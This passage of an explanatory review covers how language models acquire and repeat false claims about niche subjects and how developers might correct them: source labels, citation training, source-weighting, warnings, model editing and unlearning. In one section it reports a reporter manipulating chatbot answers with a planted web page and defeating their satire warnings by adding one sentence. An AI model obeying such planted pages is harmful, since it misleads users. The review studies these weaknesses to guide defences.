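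In one result that doesn't fit the others, the model was asked directly who an alias stood for, and it did better on statements with a label it had never encountered than on those with the reliable label. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable label did better when they combined the two stages into one. They also describe their data as a toy version of real training text. But the effect first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size, so it could be stronger in commercial models.

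Another experiment used imperfect labels. Statements with the reliable label were true 95% of the time, and statements with the unreliable label were false 95% of the time. The model relied more on a false statement with the reliable label than on a true statement with the unreliable one. If the same holds for real sites, a label could help a good site's occasional mistakes spread.

### The site-name experiment

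Allen-Zhu and Li tested labels in 2024 with invented biographies like those in their earlier work. One-eighth of the training text described people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest, which they called junk, described 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. They measured how many bits of knowledge about the first group a model stored per parameter.

Adding the junk cut this figure by a factor of up to 20, even though the model trained on the useful biographies just as often as before. With longer training, the loss shrank to threefold after 300 exposures. When the researchers put one special token in front of every useful biography, the loss was only twofold after 100 exposures and disappeared after 300. They suggest that site names would work the same way, because a model can learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

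This result is less encouraging for niche subjects than it sounds. The useful and junk biographies differed in how often their facts appeared, not in whether they were true. A record society's website may contain facts that appear nowhere else, which makes it resemble the junk. If a developer labeled every site, a model might learn less from the society's pages than it does now. The experiment didn't test this, since models learned almost nothing from the junk with or without labels.

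### Web addresses in real training text

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, January 2025) tested the idea on ordinary web text. The researchers put each page's site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. The model did not have to predict the names. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten general tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without names. The model trained without names needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

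When Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string, the average was still 56.7. Topic labels written by another model gave 56.6. The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping related pages together, and the model doesn't need to recognise "wikipedia" as the name of an encyclopedia.

The largest 2% of sites, with more than about 100 pages each, supplied 65% of the text. Labeling only those sites worked slightly less well than labeling every site, which suggests that labels on small sites help somewhat. But the differences were a few tenths of a point, and the researchers trained each model only once.

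Adding a site's address to the prompt also changed the answers. On a test of common sense without worked examples, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of the message board 4chan.

Later work only partly confirmed these results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages and put the full web address in front of 90% of them. After 60 billion tokens, the model matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. The advantage appeared only when five worked examples came before each test question, and people rarely include such examples when they ask about a niche subject. Without examples, the final averages were nearly equal, at 46.9 with addresses and 46.7 without.

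The same researchers found no benefit from broad topic labels or whole-number quality scores, and adding either to the web address removed the address's benefit. They also failed to reproduce the gain that Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps because they used different text, models and testing software.

In November 2025, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, extended the comparison to more detailed labels. These are the average scores on nine general tests after 100 billion tokens:

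| Label in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9 |
| Quality score, one digit | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every page | 47.1 |

A model trained with the two-digit quality score also matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion. Using the score and the web address together sped up early training but gave no advantage by the end. When labels were placed after the page, so that the model had to predict them, the best of these labels reduced the tokens needed by about 20%.

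Not all of the gain can come from learning which sites are reliable. The last part of an address often summarises the page, so a model can copy words from it when predicting the text. Even the five meaningless tokens produced about 40% of the full address's gain. There is some evidence that models learn about sources. When the researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal states to identify which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article, it did better on a model trained with web addresses than on an ordinary one. But *Beyond URLs* concludes that it is still unclear why labels help.

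None of these three studies tested whether labels correct a false belief about a niche subject. Their tests cover school science, common sense and general knowledge. An average gain of one point doesn't show which account of an obscure event the model would repeat.

### Train a model to name its sources

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give the code of the document that supports its answer. They generated 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about two to four invented people, and put each fact in only one document. They made the codes from the people's surnames, so a document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the code "bro-goo-aus-joh".

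The researchers first trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents and their codes. They then trained it on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the right code, and tested it on the other half. Putting the code once at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document instead of to each fact. Repeating the code after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of code was right for 47.3% of those answers. It gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time.

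Repeating the codes increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A variant that used the code only once did less damage, but its answers were longer because the model recited the rest of the document before naming it. The model also had to train on several versions of every document, each with the sentences in a different order. Documents with more facts were harder to cite. To limit these drawbacks, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labeling only sources known to be reliable.

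In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved from artificial facts to real documents. Their collection had 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, along with fictional documents the model could not have seen before. They used titles as labels, but adding the title to the end of each passage barely worked because real questions seldom repeat a document's wording.

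Their solution was to train the link between source and fact in both directions. Some of the added training questions named a document and asked for a fact from it. Others asked a question whose answer drew on several related documents, and the model had to cite the right title after each statement. Language models wrote these exercises, which came to 2.75 billion tokens, or about seven times the original text. These are the shares of correct citations for Qwen-2.5-7B:

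| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation exercises only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Titles added to passages | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Links in both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

The Wikipedia figures are high even without special training because an article's title is often just the name of its subject. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given only three examples, scored 23.0% on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and scientific papers.

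The columns also use different criteria for a correct citation. For Wikipedia and web pages, the cited document had to support the claim, which is corroborative attribution. For scientific papers and fictional documents, the model had to name the specific document behind the question. The fictional documents come closest to testing where the model learned something, and for those it named the right document about a quarter of the time.

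To test whether the model was just guessing likely titles, the researchers trained it on the fictional documents alone and grouped the questions by how easily the answer gave away the title. The share of correct citations fell from 55.9% in the easiest group to 40.0% in the hardest, where hundreds of other titles typically looked more likely than the correct one. So the model did some guessing, but it had also learned real links between facts and documents. Training on the same labeled text more times raised the model's accuracy at naming a complete document from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%.

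Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, label whole datasets instead of documents. The model trains on each example twice, once normally and once with a special trigger in front of the question and the dataset's tag after the answer:

*L* = *L*(answer) + β *L*(answer and tag, after the trigger)

β sets the weight of the second task. Users get ordinary answers, while a developer who adds the trigger also gets the tag. With five datasets, which included medical advice and questions about invented authors, two models with 8 billion parameters each gave the right tag about 96% of the time.

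A high score at this task is weak evidence that the model can report where it learned something. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier, which had no part in writing the answers, identified the right dataset about 98% of the time. Medical questions differ from questions about authors, so a model can often recognise the dataset from the topic. Mo and colleagues object that their method still worked when answers were single letters, which gave text-matching methods almost no text to match. But the model also received the question, which could still reveal the dataset.

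They also tried 199 tags, one for each invented author, and their method beat the alternatives. In another test, two datasets each supplied half the information needed for an answer. Both tags appeared somewhere in ten sampled answers 99.6% of the time, but this score did not penalise wrong tags.

Both models did worse on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, after training with this method. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, and Qwen-3-8B's from 70.1% to 68.7%. These scores are compared with those of the original models, so some of the loss may come from the additional training itself and not from the tags. Mo and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, which is roughly what a web crawl contains.

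The tags can also block a source. If the developer names a dataset in the prompt, the model refuses almost every question related to it but still answers questions about other datasets. If a source gave the model a false belief about a niche subject, blocking that source would make the model refuse the question instead of answering it wrongly.

### Labels on a niche subject

A label on a few pages carries little information about reliability. Suppose only six claims on the Penmoor record society's website can be checked against independent text, and all six are right. A site that is right 90% of the time would have all six right in 53% of cases, and a site that is right 70% of the time would have all six right in 12%. The six claims therefore favor the 90% figure over the 70% figure by less than five to one. If 100 claims could be checked and 90 were right, the ratio would be more than 100,000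 to one. A model doesn't calculate these ratios, but what it can learn about a site's reliability is still limited by the evidence in its training text.

Copying makes the evidence misleading as well as thin. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the reliable label was the one that agreed with other training text. The society calls the locomotive *Little Hester*, and 23 pages on other sites repeat the mistake. During training, the society's label would therefore appear on statements that other pages seem to confirm, including the wrong ones. A careful historian who used the correct name, *Little Esther*, might look less reliable.

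Sites are also more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose 12 of the local newspaper's 2,000 pages in the training text are about the tramway. If the newspaper is right 95% of the time on other subjects but only 50% on the tramway, its overall accuracy is still 94.7%. A label for the whole newspaper would make its tramway articles seem far more reliable than they are. The developer could label the newspaper's local history pages separately, but then the model would have only 12 pages from which to learn what that label means.

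A shared label might avoid this problem. Specialists could check small sites on many subjects, and the developer could give all the approved sites the same label, which would appear on thousands of pages. None of these studies tested this approach. Specialists would also have to identify the good pages first, and a developer who knew which pages were good could train on them more often instead.

Labels for naming sources have a different weakness, because many pages can state the same claim. Of the 36 pages that give 1911 as the tramway's closing year, only six are on the society's own site. If a model named sites in proportion to how many of these pages they have, it would name the society 17% of the time and the tourist guides 36% of the time, although the guides probably copied the date from the society. The developer could give the society's pages and the copies one label, but would have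 to find the copies first.

A model can also name a document that supports a claim but isn't where the model learned it. The models in *Cite Pretrain* had finished their original training before the researchers added any titles, and had probably already learned many of the Wikipedia facts from other pages. If a developer added labels to a few good tramway histories late in training, the model might name one of those even if it had learned the date earlier from the newspaper. Khalifa and colleagues and *Cite Pretrain* both restrict the model to a list of known titles, which ensures that the document exists, but it can still be the wrong one.

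Asking about invented entities is a useful check here too. Suppose the model cites the record society in 62% of its answers about Penmoor and 55% of its answers about three invented tramways. The difference is only 7 percentage points, so the model has mostly learned that the society is a likely source for tramway history. If it never cited the society for the invented tramways, the Penmoor citation would be a much better lead.

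## Correct the answer after training

Changing or labeling the training text helps only when a developer further trains a model or trains a new one. To correct a model that people already use, the developer can change how it chooses among retrieved pages, make it warn users or decline to answer, or adjust its parameters directly. Outsiders have fewer options, but they can publish better pages for the model to find.

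### Weigh retrieved pages by source

When retrieved pages contradict each other, the model has to favour one of them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much the named source matters. They used 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities, so the models could not already know the answers. For each question, a model received two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and chose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured

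preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named)

where *P*(A) is the probability of choosing version A. The result is positive if naming the sources helps version A more than version B. They presented every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an option for its position.

Across 13 open models, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking could be harmful on niche subjects, where the best source is often one person with a small website. A newspaper that copied the record society's mistake about *Little Hester* would outrank a historian who had checked the locomotive builder's records. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that expertise can reverse the order. They cite a 1951 study in which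 Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Repetition easily overturned the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a rival version from social media, and strengthened the rival version in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it (percentage points) |
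|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

Every model switched to the social media version when given two tables, even when both came from the same user. The models kept favouring the government's version when given one table that named two users. The switch was therefore mainly due to repeated text, and the number of sources had very little effect. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

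Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues made a trainable copy of Gemma-3-4B and adjusted it to minimise

*L* = 0.2 *D*(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 *D*(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The second trains the copy to answer as if nobody had repeated a table. The researchers trained the copy on 1,500 pairs attributed to newspapers and individuals, then tested it on pairs attributed to government agencies and social media users, with an added instruction to consider credibility. When a government table faced an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell 79%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The copy kept 72.5% of the original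 model's preference for the government's version.

The experiment tested only one small model, which chose between two answers in neat tables. Deleting identical tables would have worked just as well in this experiment, as the researchers point out, but copies on the web are often reworded. The training also made the model treat two tables from different users more like one table that names both, so it might give too little weight to two historians who reached the same conclusion separately.

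### Count sources instead of pages

A search service could merge copied and reworded pages into groups before the model reads them, and give each group one vote. If only two answers are possible and a group's account is right with probability *A*, its vote multiplies the odds of its answer by *A*/(1 − *A*).

Suppose a search about the Penmoor Tramway returns four pages. A walker's blog and two rewordings of it attribute the closure to a landslip, while an article by a regional historian attributes it to falling slate prices. The service rates the blog and its copies as 70% reliable and the historian as 90% reliable. If it counts each page separately, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7, for the landslip and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for slate prices, so it favors the landslip. If it counts the blog and its copies as one source, the landslip's figure falls to 2.3, and it favors the historian's account by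 almost four to one.

These weights can only choose between accounts that exist. If the search returns just the blog, the blog has the whole vote whether the service rates it as 70% or 20% reliable. The rating is still useful for deciding whether to answer at all. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds

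*c*/(1 + *c*)

For *c* = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the model would have to add a warning or decline to answer if a claim's only source were a blog with a 70% rating. The rating is hard to get because an obscure site has few claims that anyone can check.

### Decline to answer or add a warning

Models seldom decline to answer when they should. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third option, "Can't be answered", the sensible choice when two unattributed tables disagreed. The three OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of 1% or less. Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59.4%, but naming the sources lowered that to 45.8%.

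Commercial chatbots have also become more willing to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they refused fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. Among answered questions, the rate of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%. The end of refusals could account for roughly half of the overall rise from 18% to 35%, or more if the chatbots had been refusing the hardest questions.

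A warning keeps the information available while telling the user not to rely on it. In the experiment with 56 invented claims, only about a quarter of the answers that used an invented page carried a warning. Warnings are also of little use if whoever writes a false page can prevent them by adding one sentence. Thomas Germain, the reporter behind the hot-dog hoax, noticed that chatbots sometimes remarked that the ranking might be a joke. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain describes adding "this is not satire" to the page, after which the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

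Google has shown warnings in its ordinary search for longer. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Google had separate banners for results that matched the query poorly, results that were changing quickly, and results that might not be reliable. About 1% of queries produced a banner, nearly always the one for poor matches. The reliability banner appeared for 0.021% of queries (301) in October 2023, 0.015% in March 2024 and none in September 2024.

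The reliability banner was also erratic. When the researchers repeated the 301 queries every few hours in June 2024, an average of 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next search, often even though the search results were very similar. The banner never appeared when a query restricted the search to a named site, even one notorious for false health claims. In August 2024 it stopped appearing. The average quality score of the sites in the results had barely changed, from 0.782 in the first round to 0.792 in the third, so better results probably don't explain the banner's disappearance.

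Robertson and colleagues trained a program to recognise results like those with the reliability banner. It flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of all results pages, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had. But both the program and the quality scores depend heavily on the reputation of whole sites, so they could easily miss a niche subject if the only article about it is wrong but appears in a respectable newspaper.

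### What Google and OpenAI changed in 2026

After Google launched AI Overviews widely in May 2024, some of the first answers told people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, blamed data voids (queries with little web coverage), according to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*.

The changes reported in 2026 mostly address manipulation and harm. In January, Google withdrew some AI Overviews on liver-related searches after the Guardian found dangerous health information in them, according to Gizmodo. In February, when Germain published the hot-dog story, Google said its ranking systems kept results 99% free of spam, and OpenAI said it took steps to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools. In May, Google reworded its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms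 spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Sites that break the policy can drop in the rankings or disappear from them. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google told reporters it already enforced these rules and had only clarified them.

Some less public changes also seem to be under way. In Germain's follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray suggests that Google and ChatGPT may be leaving out companies suspected of self-promotion while still citing those companies' pages. Germain also noticed more labels on some answers. These are outsiders' impressions, and manipulation still worked that same week, when a search specialist got Google to praise his skill at building sandcastles.

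A spam policy doesn't help with an honest page that is wrong, such as the record society's, or make the system decline to answer when it has found nothing. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, observed in October that Google often shows an AI Overview even when no web page matches the query. One reasonably declined by saying that the query looked like a typing error, but others tried to answer. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that the feature "can and will make mistakes". That warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help a user identify one that rests on a single page.

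### Publish a better page

Anyone with better evidence can publish it where a web-searching model will find it. The page should use the words people are likely to search for, including mistaken ones. A historian correcting the locomotive's name should mention both *Little Hester* and *Little Esther*, since a user who knows only the wrong name will search for that one. The site also has to be visible to search engines, as the experiment with invented claims showed.

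The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether corrections of this kind work. Starting in February 2026, it asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about false claims just before it published its fact checks, and again afterwards. Its results, published in August, list 33 major errors from before the fact checks came out and six from after. Every chatbot that had said a fake picture of a Ryanair window was real corrected itself, as did every chatbot that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected answers about a fake image of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in Parliament.

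Five of the six later errors remained from before. For example, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. In the sixth, which was new, Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Full Fact does not report how many claims it tested, so the success rate is unknown.

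Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer interface, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its own check after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the check can't show how the website would have answered before they were published. OpenAI also said that its developer interface differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and that giving the models links to social media posts instead of the images affected the results.

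A change after publication may be a coincidence. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes asking chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some changed materially over time. A fairer test would include similar claims that nobody corrected:

effect = change for the corrected claim − average change for the uncorrected claims

Suppose the share of answers that blame slate prices for the Penmoor closure rises from 8% to 71% after the historian publishes a page. Over the same weeks, the share of correct answers about three other obscure tramways rises from 20% to 29%. The page's effect is then 63 − 9 = 54 percentage points.

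Most of Full Fact's claims concerned pictures and breaking news, for which reliable pages usually appear within days. Chatbots do fairly well when such pages exist. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them, while AI summaries above search results did worse. The title of Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* suggests the same, although that study relied on existing PolitiFact articles. On a niche subject, it may take years before a historian has time to write a correction.

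### Edit a single fact in the weights

Better pages don't help when the model answers without searching. *Model editing* changes a particular fact by adjusting a small part of the parameters. ROME, a method from 2022, treats one layer of the model as a lookup table *W*, which turns a list of numbers representing the subject (the key *k*) into a list representing what the model knows about it (the value). To replace the old value *Wk* with a new value *v*, ROME computes

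*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

*C* describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the edited layer returns the new value for that subject. The edit can also change the values for similar subjects. The value for another subject with key *j* shifts by the correction to the first subject's value multiplied by (*j*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)/(*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*). If that ratio is 0.3 for another quarry tramway, that tramway's value moves by 30% of the correction.

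Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, tried five methods on medical facts. They counted a fact as rare if fewer than ten documents in PubMed, a database of medical papers, mentioned both of the things it connects, such as a disease and its treatment. These are the results for rare facts:

| Method | Correct on the edited question | Correct on rewordings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
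|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| MEMIT (edits several layers) | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| MEND (a trained editing program) | 91.3% | 46.8% | 89.6% |
| IKE (puts the fact in the prompt) | 83.9% | 43.7% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 32.5% | 40.4% | 96.8% |

Most of these edits don't fully change a belief as defined here, because the new answer often disappears when someone rewords the question. ROME came closest to a complete edit, but it also changed about one in six unrelated answers. Its edits carried over to rewordings 72.5% of the time for facts with at least a thousand documents, and the rate was only modestly different for rarer facts.

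Facts with several right answers were harder to get right. A disease may have many complications, and each edit supplies only one. Yi and colleagues found that 90.4% of the rare facts had several right answers. For BioMedLM, a model trained on medical papers, accuracy on rare facts with a single answer was 42% higher than on those with several before editing, and still 16% higher after editing with ROME. An edit would suit the tramway's closing year, which has one answer, but not the reasons for its closure, which may have several.

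### Fine-tune on corrective documents

A developer can instead write many documents that state the correct account and train the existing model on them. Slocum and colleagues found that this training usually implanted claims much more deeply than edits did.

For the Penmoor Tramway, the documents should give the locomotive's correct name in varied settings, such as a timetable, a museum label and an interview, and in answers to questions asked from both directions ("What was the locomotive called?" and "Which tramway owned *Little Esther*?"). Mixing in ordinary web pages should limit the damage training does to the model's other knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues saw a small model's knowledge of old facts collapse when they trained it on facts about new people. Other niche facts are probably most at risk, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include them.

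Training a model on corrective documents works about as well for false claims as for true ones, so a mistake in the documents could become as firm a belief as the one it replaced. Training on ten thousand rewordings of one historian's article also makes that historian the new dominant source. If experts disagree, the documents should describe the disagreement and present each view roughly in proportion to its support among them.

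### Unlearn a claim

*Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge without supplying a replacement. One common version reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text while continuing it on other text:

*L* = −*L*(text to forget) + λ*L*(text to keep)

Lowering this total raises the loss on the unwanted text, and λ controls how strongly the developer protects everything else. On a niche subject the two kinds of text are hard to separate, because the pages with the wrong claim may also be the source of most of the model's information about the subject. A model that no longer gives a website's wrong closing year for the tramway may also substitute a year typical of such lines, which is no improvement.

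Knowledge removed from a model can also return. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge through further training. Models that had never trained on the material resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing post-training methods. Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues also showed that a model's failure on every question about a fact is weak evidence that the fact is gone. Nobody is likely to try to restore an unlearned claim about a tramway, but the model could relearn it from routine updates that include the same website.

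### Match the remedy to the cause

Whichever method the developer uses, they need to repeat the original tests with search on and off, and also ask about neighbouring facts and other tramways. A claim that comes from both the model's weights and its search results needs correcting in both places. If the developer edits the name *Little Hester* out of the weights but the society's page remains the top search result, users will keep getting the wrong name whenever the model searches.

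| Diagnosed cause | Remedy | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one web page outweigh a better page | Group the copies, or train the model to ignore repetition | Schuster and colleagues cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model | Real agreement between independent sources may count for less |
| A search finds only one doubtful page | Warn the user or decline to answer | Weak: Robertson and colleagues found Google's reliability banners rare and erratic | Users may ignore warnings or lose correct information |
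| Good evidence exists, but no findable page contains it | Publish a page in the words people search for | Full Fact saw many answers improve, but some errors persisted | The new page may become the next dominant source |
| Someone wrote pages to manipulate answers | Demote or exclude the pages | Mostly company statements and outsiders' impressions | Small organisations' true statements about themselves may disappear |
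| The model guesses and has no source | Train it to admit that it doesn't know | Guessing rates vary widely between current models | It may decline questions it could answer |
| One wrong fact in the weights | Edit the model | Yi and colleagues got 98% on the edited question with ROME, but 68% on rewordings | ROME changed about 16% of unrelated answers |
| A detailed false account in the weights | Fine-tune on varied corrective documents | Slocum and colleagues planted claims that usually survived challenges | Other niche facts may fade, and new mistakes take hold firmly |
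| Knowledge in the weights that the model should not state at all | Unlearn it | Weak: further training can bring the knowledge back | The model may guess instead, or lose related knowledge |
| An unrepresentative source dominates the training text, and a new version is due | Change the training text and retrain | Strong for whole subjects, thin for single sites | High cost, and web search can still return the same pages |
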